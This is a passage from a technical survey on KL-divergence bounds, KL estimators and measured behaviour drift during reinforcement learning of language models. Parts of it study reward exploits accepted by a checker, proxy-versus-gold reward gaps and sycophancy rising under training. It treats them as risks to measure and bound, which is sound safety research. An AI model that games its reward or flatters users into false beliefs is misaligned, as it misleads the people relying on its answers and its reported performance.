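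The difference came from the shared weights. Each problem on which the checker accepted a wrong answer also raised the probability of that answer on other problems, and each problem on which the checker rejected it lowered that probability. With separate parameters for each problem, the effect almost disappeared. The average of 16.0% is uncertain, because one of the ten runs ended at 56% and the median was 11%, but wrong answers increased with sharing at every learning rate at which training converged. All 64 problems were in the training set. The same formula for the change in log-probability applies to a prompt outside the training set, where only other prompts contribute to the change.

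### Updates and the distance from the base

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of responses, and the algorithm takes several update steps on that batch. A trust region limits how far those steps can move the policy, so that the batch still gives a reasonable estimate of the new policy's reward. The limit applies to the distance from the policy that generated the batch, so it resets each round.

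In the small-move regime, D is about half the variance of log(Q/P) under the base policy. After n updates, log(Q/P) is the sum of the log ratios of the individual updates. If each update costs δ nats and they all push in the same direction, the log ratios add up to n times a single one and the variance grows by n². If the log ratios are uncorrelated, the variances simply add. The distance from the base is therefore about

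n²δ for updates in one direction, and nδ for updates in unrelated directions.

With 100 updates of 0.00001 nats each, the total KL is 0.001 nats if the updates' directions are unrelated and 0.1 nats if they are the same. The small-move ceiling is then 4.5% of a feature's standard deviation in the first case and 45% in the second. Updates can also cancel out, which returns the total to zero. If we know only that each of n updates is limited to δ nats, we can therefore tell little about where the total lies between 0 and n²δ.

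When updates are large, the KL from the base can exceed even n²δ. Suppose one update raises a behaviour's probability from one in a trillion to 0.1%, and a second raises it to 1%. The KL divergences of the two updates are 0.020 and 0.014 nats, which sum to 0.034. The rule for steps in one direction, adapted to unequal steps, gives 0.067. The actual KL from the base is 0.220 nats. A developer who wants a bound relative to the base therefore has to keep the base model and measure KL against it.

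#### What the trust region controls

The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), computes the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to move it further out. This does not limit KL directly. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that half the average distance of this ratio from 1 is the total variation between the two next-token distributions. PPO's rule therefore amounts to estimating the total variation from a single token.

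They give two examples of how one token's ratio can mislead. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves only 1% of the probability but gives a ratio of 100, far outside PPO's clipping range. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% but gives a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the range. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the first change produces a KL of 0.036 nats and the second 0.429, so PPO can allow the change with twelve times the KL and block the other.

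Their replacement, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the divergence instead. Its simplest version divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and all other tokens, and limits the change in the sampled token's probability. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, training was more stable and reached higher scores than with ratio clipping. The simplest version may still miss large changes in probability among the other tokens.

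They also prove two lower bounds on the gain from an update. Each subtracts a penalty for error from a first-order estimate of the gain. If rewards lie between −ξ and ξ and responses have at most T tokens, the first penalty is 2ξT(T − 1)·d², where d is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions at any point in any response. The second is 4ξ times the expected sum of these total variations over a response. Suppose an update changes the next-token distribution at one position out of 500, by a total variation of 0.1. The first penalty is then 4,990ξ, which makes the bound useless because the average reward can't change by more than 2ξ. The second is 0.4ξ. A bound based on the sum is therefore far more informative for the sparse changes found in mathematical training, but it still covers only one update and doesn't measure the distance from the base.

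The KL divergence measured across an update may be above zero before the weights change. Many systems generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical weights.

### Estimating KL from samples

Computing D exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers sample responses from Q and average some function of the likelihood ratio L = Q/P. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three functions:

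- k1 = log L
- k2 = (log L)²/2
- k3 = log L + 1/L − 1

k1 is unbiased because its average under Q is D by definition. But log L is negative for any response that Q makes less likely, so the average of k1 over a small sample can be negative even though KL never is. k2 cannot be negative and has little bias for small moves. k3 also cannot be negative, and it stays unbiased as long as Q can produce everything that P can, because the term it adds to k1 then has an average of zero under Q.

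Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both as multiples of the true KL. The row for 5 nats extends his example using the exact formulas for normal distributions.

| True KL (nats) | k1 bias | k1 spread | k2 bias | k2 spread | k3 bias | k3 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
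| 0.005 | 0 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 30 |

Estimating a KL of 0.005 nats to within 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 5 nats, it takes 40 samples with k1 and about 88,000 with k3. The relative precision of k1 improves as the policy moves because the standard deviation of log L grows with the square root of the KL. k3 becomes less precise at large KL because it includes a 1/L term, whose variance grows exponentially with the KL.

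#### Rare large ratios

k3 is so noisy at 5 nats because of responses that were common under P and have become rare under Q. In the normal example, half of the average of 1/L comes from samples with a probability of 0.08%. A typical sample of 100 contains none of them, and k3 then comes out too low. The error can be as large as 1 nat, because the missing term has an average of 1.

k1 can fail in the opposite case, where a response is rare under Q but was far rarer under P. Take the earlier policy that raises the probability of an exploit from one in a billion to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Its KL is 0.151 nats. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, and L is then 0.99 for every response in it. k1 gives −0.01 nats and k3 gives 0.00005. The samples agree perfectly with one another, so their spread gives no hint that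 anything is missing.

Neither estimator can give a firm upper limit on D from samples alone. If 1,000 sampled responses contain no exploit, exploits could still make up 0.3% of the policy's responses. Each could have a log ratio of 100 or more, which would add at least 0.3 nats to D.

#### Using the whole vocabulary

A better estimator uses the chain rule. At each position in a sampled response, both models compute the probability of every possible next token, so the KL between the two next-token distributions can be calculated exactly. The sum of these KLs over positions is an unbiased estimate of D, and it is never negative because no KL is negative. Statisticians call this method Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that the estimator's variance is never higher than that of k1.

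It can also detect a behaviour that never appears in the sample. If the exploit above differs from all other responses in its first token, the calculation at that position gives the full 0.151 nats, whichever response the developer draws. If the exploit only becomes likely after a rare opening, the sample must contain that opening for the calculation to detect the exploit.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts with 4,000 responses each. The table shows the estimates from one response per prompt.

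| Estimator | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3, applied to whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Whole vocabulary | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The whole-vocabulary estimator has about half the variance of k1, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The spread of k3 came mainly from prompts that invite negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned model rarely. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical errors in computing 1/L, but the mean would also be low if the samples miss rare responses. Training software usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, which makes the ratios less extreme.

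The extra computation is small, because a language model already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) used this estimator in post-training and describes the overhead as negligible. But training software that stores only the probability of each sampled token can't use the estimator.

#### Estimates inside the training loop

All of these estimators need samples from the policy whose divergence they estimate. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation states that if the tokens come from any other source, the average of k3 is still a non-negative divergence but estimates neither KL(Q‖P) nor KL(P‖Q). This applies to a batch sampled from a slightly older policy, unless the developer reweights it.

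Even an unbiased estimate of KL can produce the wrong training signal. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting an estimate from the reward with adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In the paper's experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, adding k1 to the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse.

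Adding k3 to the loss is common practice because the popular algorithm GRPO does it. Training was stable, but according to Shah and colleagues' formula, the gradient is on average that of the KL in the opposite direction, KL(P‖Q), at each token, rather than that of D. KL(P‖Q) mainly penalises making the base policy's responses less likely, and hardly penalises new ones. Raising the exploit's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a D of 0.151 nats but a KL(P‖Q) of only 0.010 nats. A penalty weight λ in such a run therefore does not correspond to a pressure of 1/λ, and the tilt formula may predict the wrong shift. A bound that uses a properly measured D remains valid.

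#### Clipped log ratios

Some developers also clip log L to the range [−τ, τ], for a chosen threshold τ, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting error in the KL by the average amount by which |log L| exceeds τ. More data does not reduce this error, because the clipped average converges to the wrong value.

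The exploit has a log ratio of 16.1. Clipping log ratios at 5 makes the estimated KL converge to 0.040 nats instead of 0.151. The policy can exceed a worst-case bound calculated from 0.040.

Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimises their bound on the total error in the training objective. The share of responses it clips depends on the number of prompts and responses, and is about 14% for 1,000 prompts with four responses each at 95% confidence. The exploit makes up 1% of responses, so in this example the rule would set the threshold at 0.01, the size of the log ratio for ordinary responses, and the estimate would no longer reflect the exploit. Such a threshold may be reasonable for stabilising training, but a developer who needs D for a bound should recompute it without clipping.

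For a fixed total number of responses, their sampling bound is smallest with one response per prompt. More responses per prompt are worthwhile if reading a new prompt takes a lot of compute. If it takes eight times as much as generating a response, the best number is four. Spreading the sample over many prompts also helps find the rare prompts on which the policy has moved a long way. If a type of prompt occurs once in 1,000, sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including it, while sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance.

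## Measured drift compared with the theory

The worst-case bounds are theorems, so experiments cannot refute them, but experiments can measure how close real training comes to the bounds. They can also test the approximate predictions that a feature shifts in proportion to its covariance with the reward and that the shift grows with the square root of KL. The recent experiments mostly test the first prediction, which holds well near the policy on which researchers measured the covariance and less well as training moves away from that policy.

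### A forecast made before training

Wang and colleagues tested the covariance law by editing reward models in known ways and predicting how the edits would change a policy. They started from six "parent" policies, each a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning from a different random seed.

To edit a reward model, they trained it on pairs of responses that were identical except that one formatting feature had been deleted from one of them. The four features were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Shifting the training labels on these pairs raised or lowered the feature's value, meaning the average reward a response loses when the feature is deleted. Eight edited reward models covered half of the sixteen possible combinations of high and low values. A ninth, the placebo, was trained on the same pairs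 with unshifted labels, so any difference between an edited run and the placebo run from the same parent comes from the change in values. Six parents and nine reward models gave 54 runs of 200 steps each.

Before the first run, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent and scored them with all the reward models. They used each feature's covariance with the change in reward to forecast how the feature would shift, and did not change the forecasts afterwards. Under two of the edits, responses grew until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, so a rule in the analysis plan excluded those edits from the main results. The other six edits, each measured on four formatting features, gave 24 average changes. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six parents, and all 20 changes were in the forecast direction.

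Forecasting the size of a change is harder. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with an explained share, which is 1 if the forecasts match every change and 0 if they do no better than a forecast of no change. They calculated it for response length and the two most common formatting features. They compared their forecasts with those of a predictor that multiplies the change in the features' reward weights by the covariances among the features, and so ignores any change in reward that the listed features don't capture.

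| Feature, steps 160–200 | Share explained by covariance | Share explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The rival prediction also got all 20 directions right, so the perfect record on direction is weak evidence for the covariance law in particular. The evidence that distinguishes the two comes from length. Length has no reward of its own, because nobody can remove it without changing the rest of the response. But a reward model that rewards headers more also tends to give higher scores to the long responses that contain them, and the covariance with the whole change in reward includes this effect.

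The 82% should be interpreted with care because each predictor was fitted with a separate coefficient for each feature. The theory requires the coefficients that convert covariance into a shift to be equal. They were nearly equal for headers (47), list markers (41) and length (49), but the coefficient was 3.9 for lists of resources, which appeared in only 3% of the parents' responses. A single coefficient for all features still explained 82%. The low coefficient for lists of resources is why prices predicted the shifts better than covariance in one comparison outside the original plan. With length left out and one coefficient for all four formatting features, prices explained 69% and covariance 38%.

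The law also held for larger shifts than its derivation can justify. Under one edit, the forecast rise in list markers was 1.92 within-prompt standard deviations and the observed rise was 1.95. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the coefficient times the standard deviation of the change in reward must have been at least 1.9, which is not small. The law may have held because the linear formula is exact at any pressure when the feature and the reward are jointly normal, and counts of headers or tokens may be closer to meeting that condition than a yes-or-no behaviour is.

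An edit designed for an experiment may be easier to forecast than one a developer would make, so Wang and colleagues also replaced the reward model with three better ones, trained on more data or from a different base model. They reused the coefficients from the earlier runs without fitting anything new. The forecasts got all 7 stable directions right and explained 66% of the change at step 200, or 74% after they added the other three parents. The largest error was with the Llama-based reward model, where the policy added about three times as many headers as forecast.

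The original runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the spread of those rewards, so the covariance has to use rewards scaled the same way. With that scaling, the forecasts for GRPO were correct for all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change. These results come from one small policy and mostly from one family of reward models.

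### When the forecast stops working

Developers usually edit a reward model to improve quality, and they care about headers only as a symptom. Wang and colleagues measured quality with a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. The gap between the proxy reward, which training had optimised, and the gold reward is also a feature, so its covariance with the change in reward forecasts how the gap will change. The researchers ranked the six edits by this forecast and by the observed change in the gap. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

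| Runs | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, six parents | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| RLOO with equal reward spread, three parents | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| GRPO, three parents | 0.89 | −0.83 |

Six edits give only a coarse ranking, and the parents are not independent evidence because they all had the same edits. But the late correlation was negative for every parent in all three sets of runs. The ranking by the observed gap reversed between step 25 and step 200, so a developer who stopped a trial after 30 steps would have picked the wrong edit. The ranking of the three real upgrades did not reverse.

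Only the forecasts of the gap failed in this way; those of headers, list markers and length were still good at the same late steps. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each feature had contributed to the gap at the start and applied those estimates to the observed shifts. By this calculation, the features should have narrowed the gap by 0.011 on average, but it had widened by 0.118. So the late increase came from something other than the five features they tracked.

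The gap forecasts were also wrong in size, even where their order was right. Under the upgrade trained on 80,000 comparisons, the covariance was −0.065. With the coefficient of about 45 that fits headers and length, the gap should have shrunk by 2.9, but it shrank by 0.38. Together with the small coefficient for resource lists, this suggests that the theory's single coefficient holds within a group of common, easily changed features but can be off by a factor of ten outside it.

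The forecasts were wrong for the edits that lowered the reward for headers. In those runs, the policy kept removing headers until the end and removed two to three times as many as forecast. When an edit raised the reward, the number of headers settled within about 50 steps. The policies that kept removing headers also moved furthest from their starting point in KL. Across the six edits, the extra KL had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.89 with how much the gap between forecast and measurement widened late in the run.

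Wang and colleagues found this pattern after the fact, then tested it on new runs with a price rise and a price cut of equal size. The policy again moved further after the cut, in all nine combinations of parent and penalty weight. The other half of the pattern did not replicate, as gold reward did not reliably fall with the extra KL (the rank correlation was −0.35, and they had required −0.5 or lower). A forecast also failed near the start of training, where the covariance law should be most accurate. Compared with a price rise, a price cut changed formatting only about half as fast as forecast.

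They measured the covariance again on the policies at step 400. It had changed a great deal after the cut, which the theory allows.

| Policy at step 400 | Covariance relative to the start, λ = 0.02 | Relative to the start, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| After the price cut | 2.08 | −2.06 |

The incentive to remove formatting had doubled with the heavier penalty but reversed with the lighter one, so the reward model with the lighter penalty now rewarded formatting relative to the placebo. This happened for all three parents, and Wang and colleagues do not know why. After the penalty increase at λ = 0.02, the covariance had fallen to 0.68 of its initial value, almost the same as for a policy trained on the placebo.

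The number of steps for which a first-order forecast stays accurate therefore varies. In these experiments, it was 200 steps for common formatting features and about 30 for the gap between the two rewards. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking KL from the start and recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint, which requires one more round of sampling and scoring.

### Where training stops

If training reached the exponential tilt, halving the KL penalty weight would double both the shift and the time needed to reach it, but leave the initial speed unchanged. Wang and colleagues checked this by increasing the reward deduction for headers and list markers together and training for 400 steps at each of three KL penalty weights.

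| Penalty weight λ | Final shift (formatting elements per response) | Time constant (steps) | Initial speed (elements per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial speed hardly depends on λ, as predicted. Reducing λ fourfold should have made the final shift four times as large, but it was only 1.9 times as large. The policy settled short of the tilt, so the shortfall isn't simply due to stopping the run too early.

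In the later test with equal price changes, the tilt formula gives a coefficient of 1/λ = 200 at λ = 0.005. The response to a price rise levelled off at about 45, which is 23% of that value and close to the coefficients in the 54 main runs. At λ = 0.02, the response to a price rise reached 26% of the tilt value, while the response to a price cut reached about 90%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimiser adds a hidden pull towards the starting policy, perhaps through finite step sizes or clipped updates. Adding a constant λ₀ to the penalty weight fitted the three curves about as well as giving each curve its own final shift and time constant. The estimate of λ₀ was 0.0065 in these runs, 0.0029 after the penalty weight was later raised, and zero after it was cut, so λ₀ describes only some runs at best.

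1/λ is therefore a poor guide to the effective pressure. Forecasts of the shift based on the penalty weight alone would usually have been wrong by a factor of about four. A coefficient fitted on one earlier run in the same training set-up gave much better forecasts.

### How much of the ceiling training used

For small moves from the starting policy, the ceiling on a shift is sd(f)·√(2D), where sd(f) is the feature's within-prompt standard deviation and D is the KL divergence of whole responses. To calculate how much of that ceiling a training run used, we need the shift, sd(f) and D, all relative to the same starting policy. None of the recent experiments in this section reports all three.

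Wang and colleagues come closest. They report shifts in standard deviations, but relative to the placebo run, and they report the KL per token from the starting policy minus the placebo run's KL per token. Responses were about 500 tokens long at the start, so the ceiling in the table is based on 500 times this extra KL. The table compares that ceiling with the largest shift among the three main features.

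| Prices in the edited reward model | Extra KL per token | Extra KL per response (nats) | Ceiling (sd) | Largest shift (sd) | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers down, lists up | 0.091 | 46 | 9.5 | 1.95 | 20% |
| Headers down, lists down | 0.069 | 35 | 8.3 | 1.45 | 17% |
| Headers up, lists up | 0.045 | 23 | 6.7 | 2.05 | 31% |
| Headers up, lists down | 0.008 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.18 | 42% |
| Headers, lists and summaries up | 0.006 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 33% |
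| Headers and summaries up, lists down | −0.001 | below 0 | none | 0.54 | none |

The calculation is flawed because it treats the difference between two policies' KLs from the start as the KL between them. Two policies can be equally far from the start and still be far from each other. The policy in the last row ended slightly closer to the start than the placebo policy did, yet its responses were half a standard deviation longer. The other fractions have the same flaw, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. If they are roughly right, the feature that moved most shifted by between a sixth and two fifths of its ceiling, and the others shifted by smaller fractions.

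An extra 46 nats of KL is far too large to put any useful limit on how far a yes-or-no behaviour can shift, yet the most visible effect was a change of two standard deviations in formatting. Most of the KL must have come from changes that nobody was tracking.

These runs also test the formula that KL equals the squared pressure times half the variance of the reward. In one set of RLOO runs, Wang and colleagues rescaled the edited reward models to have the same within-prompt spread at the start, so every edit should have produced about the same KL at equal pressure. Instead, the extra KL ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 nats per token, or about 0.5 to 30 nats per response. The formula failed at these distances, and no other quantity they computed at the start predicted the extra KL in both sets of RLOO runs.

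### Accounting for an update after it happens

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation, the exact form of the law. It requires the updated policy, so it explains a change that has already happened. Since the equation is a theorem, the experiments test whether practical sample sizes are enough to estimate it.

In the first experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint. Sycophancy was measured on 512 questions with wrong hints, as how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option.

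After 100 updates, the models trained on hints with at least 50% accuracy followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained on hints with 10% or 25% accuracy, or on no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on the final answers. In every condition, the sum of the estimated covariances over all updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

If the model starts by choosing each option a quarter of the time, the small-push formula predicts a dividing line at 25% correct hints. When the hint is right, following it and earning the reward are the same event, so their covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. When the hint is wrong, following it rules out the reward, so the covariance is −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625. The average over prompts is therefore zero when 25% of the hints are right, negative below that and positive above it. The results agree with this prediction, although the experiment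 has no condition between 25% and 50%.

The formula can also fail on particular prompts. Every hint in the test questions was wrong, so the covariance was negative on each question. An exponential tilt would therefore have made the model less likely to follow the hint, but the trained model was almost certain to follow it. Training had changed weights that all prompts share, and a small model that is poor at arithmetic cannot easily distinguish right hints from wrong ones. The covariance predicted the average change over the training prompts but had the wrong sign for prompts with wrong hints, which are the ones that matter for safety.

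In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a two-billion-parameter Qwen model while it learned to solve word problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they were reading, so that the same text always received the same score. For the ten features that had correlated with the reward at the start, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, and the slope of one against the other was 1.02.

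Features that initially correlated positively with correctness generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell, as a first-order account predicts. They stopped changing after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising through all 20. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of the change but not when it would stop.

These runs also allow a rough calculation of how far one update could have moved any feature. Soubki and colleagues report the effective sample size, out of 512 samples, after reweighting to the new policy, which gives an estimated χ² of between 0.06 and 0.39 per update. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, one update could then have shifted a feature by at most 0.24 to 0.62 standard deviations. The researchers do not report the features' standard deviations, so it is unknown how close the actual shifts came to this limit.

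Training all the layers also changed the scores of fixed texts, so the second term of the Price equation was no longer zero. This term averaged 55% of the size of the measured change for features that had correlated positively with the reward, and 2% for those that had correlated negatively. One feature fell by about 0.05 in each run over the first three updates. The shift towards texts with high scores raised it by about 0.10, but the change in how the network represented the same texts lowered it by about 0.15, so a forecast from the covariance alone would have had the wrong sign.

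By then the reweighting had almost broken down, because the effective sample size was only 6 to 12 out of 512. Estimates from old samples quickly become unreliable, even when the reweighting formula is exact. Soubki and colleagues checked this feature with fresh samples from both policies and found the same opposing effects. For one of the control features, however, the fresh estimate in one run was −0.04, compared with +0.01 originally.

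### The direction of drift in sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their mean-gap condition, which predicts only whether selection makes sycophancy more or less common. They added a false belief or a challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

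One experiment divided the prompts by whether agreeing responses scored higher than the alternatives, then applied best-of-n to a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Selecting from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The theory predicted these directions correctly even though the score gap was measured on responses from a different model, whereas the covariance law strictly requires samples from the base policy. The experiment tested only the direction of the shift, and did not measure KL or compare the shift's size with the theory.

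A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the starting model on the full set of prompts, even though agreeing responses scored higher on only a minority of them. This is consistent with the theory, because a minority of prompts with large score gaps and divided responses can outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues do not show whether this happened.

### Rare behaviours and a large model

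Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the only test covered here that is near the scale of current systems. Beam has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active per token. The company wanted to know which behaviours in its fine-tuned model would grow during reinforcement learning and which would fade.

It measured two things before training: the share π of responses that showed a behaviour, and the advantage g, which is how much higher those responses scored than the others, in within-prompt standard deviations. It then modelled the behaviour's log-odds as changing at the rate

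2c·g·π(1 − π),

where c is a constant for the training recipe. This is a version of the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of a type in a population.

If the pressure in an exponential tilt increased slowly, the log-odds would change at a rate that depends on the reward gap and not directly on π. Reflection AI's equation has an extra factor of π(1 − π) because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that it samples. Under the tilt, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about as much pressure as going from 10% to 50%, since each move changes the log-odds by a little over 2. Under Reflection AI's equation, with a constant advantage, the first move takes 68 times as long as the second.

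This could be why Wang and colleagues found such a small coefficient for resource lists. At a rate of 3%, the extra factor is 12% of its value at 50%, and the coefficient was about 9% of the coefficients for the common features. The match may be a coincidence, because headers and length are counts and the equation is for yes-or-no behaviours. The equation also assumes each behaviour has its own parameter, so a rare behaviour that shares weights with a common one could grow faster than the equation predicts.

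Reflection AI applied the same reasoning to the reward itself, which should rise at c times its within-prompt standard deviation. It fitted c on one run and predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 training runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which means the equation accounts for about 62% of the variance in the gains. A simpler predictor, the score the model would get if only the best of several attempts counted, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounts for about 21%. The correlations don't measure whether the predicted gains were the right size.

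The company reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a given reward would increase or reduce unwanted behaviours, such as needless formatting. The company used these predictions to choose filters and changes to the reward. The report describes the results in a few paragraphs, without KL values, and no one outside the company has replicated them. Still, they suggest that the covariance law is useful for models much larger than those in the academic experiments.

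### Reward against the square root of KL

The oldest evidence concerns the reward itself. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers plotted reward against √KL and found straight lines. The square-root formula predicts this shape, with a slope of ρ·sd(r)·√2. For an exact tilt of a normally distributed reward, ρ is 1 and the line stays straight at any KL. A straight line with a lower slope would mean that part of the KL came from changes that did not affect the reward, so the shape alone cannot show how close training came to the ceiling.

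Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold reward, the score from the large reward model that stood in for human judgement. With d = √KL, the curves were

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve starts as a straight line with slope a. According to the small-push formula, a should equal √2 times the standard deviation of the gold reward times its correlation with the proxy under the base policy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, a reversal that the small-push formula cannot describe.

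The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right near zero, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, while the upper bound on a small shift has a finite slope. The curve summarises results over the range of KLs in the experiments, so using it to predict the effect of a very small KL would overestimate the gain.

Wang and colleagues have since shown that the relation between KL and gold reward depends on the reward model. When they edited the same proxy in different ways, the resulting policies moved different distances from the base policy, with different effects on quality. A curve fitted to one reward model may therefore not hold after a developer changes that model.

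Researchers have also used KL to predict forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They found that the KL between the trained and original models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, whichever method trained it. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less, which they attribute to the method's tendency to find solutions close to the original model.

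None of the inequalities in the earlier sections implies this relationship, because forgetting happens on prompts outside the new task. It has to come from the way a network's weights link its behaviour on different tasks, so it could change with the model, the tasks or the training data. It also concerns the average loss over a set of old skills, so a model with a low KL on the new task could still have entirely lost a particular skill or safeguard.

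## What the bounds can and cannot decide about safety

Developers usually start from the highest rate of a behaviour they can tolerate, and want to know how far training can move the policy before the rate could exceed it. For a yes-or-no behaviour with base rate p and highest tolerable rate q, the exact limit is kl(q‖p), and no policy with a KL below this limit can exceed q. These limits are so small that most useful training exceeds them.

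### From a tolerated rate to a KL budget

Suppose the base policy shows a behaviour in 50% of its responses, and the rate has to stay below 55% whatever the training rewards. The budget is

0.55·ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45·ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.0050 nats per response.

For a harm with a base rate of 0.01% that has to stay below 0.1%, it is

0.001·ln(10) + 0.999·ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats per response.

The small-move formula, sd(f)·√(2D), would give a limit of 0.004 nats in the second case, which is too high. A policy with that much KL could raise the harm rate to about 0.2%, twice the tolerated rate.

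| Base rate | Tolerated rate | Largest KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0039 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.082 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0014 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.000014 |

Making a rare behaviour ten times more common requires a KL divergence of at least about 14 times its base rate, in nats, so the KL limit that rules out a tenfold rise shrinks in proportion to the base rate. If the aim is instead to keep the behaviour below a fixed rate of 1%, the limit is higher for rarer behaviours, but lowering the base rate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, raises it only about sixfold.

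Severe harms require the smallest KL budgets. A model that answers a million requests a day with a harm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 harmful responses a day. A developer who could accept only ten a day would need the budget in the last row of the table, which is 0.00000003 nats per token for a 500-token response.

### What current training spends

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that apply the same layers repeatedly, reports the KL from the reference policy for several training runs. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the KL grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on the MATH problem set it reached only 0.003, and in four runs with a lower learning rate it stayed near 0.0002. The table shows how far a behaviour could shift at these values, assuming they are per response.

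| Run | KL (nats) | Highest rate from a base of 50% | Highest rate from a base of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.0002 | 51.0% | 0.036% |
| MATH | 0.003 | 53.9% | 0.16% |
| GSM8K, end of run | 0.084 | 70.2% | 2.0% |

Only the runs with the low learning rate would meet both tolerances above, and those runs barely changed the model. *Closing the Loop* recommends treating a persistently tiny KL as an early sign that a run will not improve the model. Training logs often report KL per token. If the three values are per token, they would equal 0.04, 0.6 and 17 nats per response for responses of 200 tokens, and no run would meet either tolerance.

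*LoGRA* (2026) sets a KL budget for each update, which falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats over 300 updates. The method subtracts a software mismatch, averaged over tokens, from this budget, so the budget also appears to be per token. On a 1,000-token response, the first update could then use 0.2 nats, 40 times the whole budget for the 50% behaviour. If all 300 updates used their full budgets and moved the policy in unrelated directions, the total would be 33 nats.

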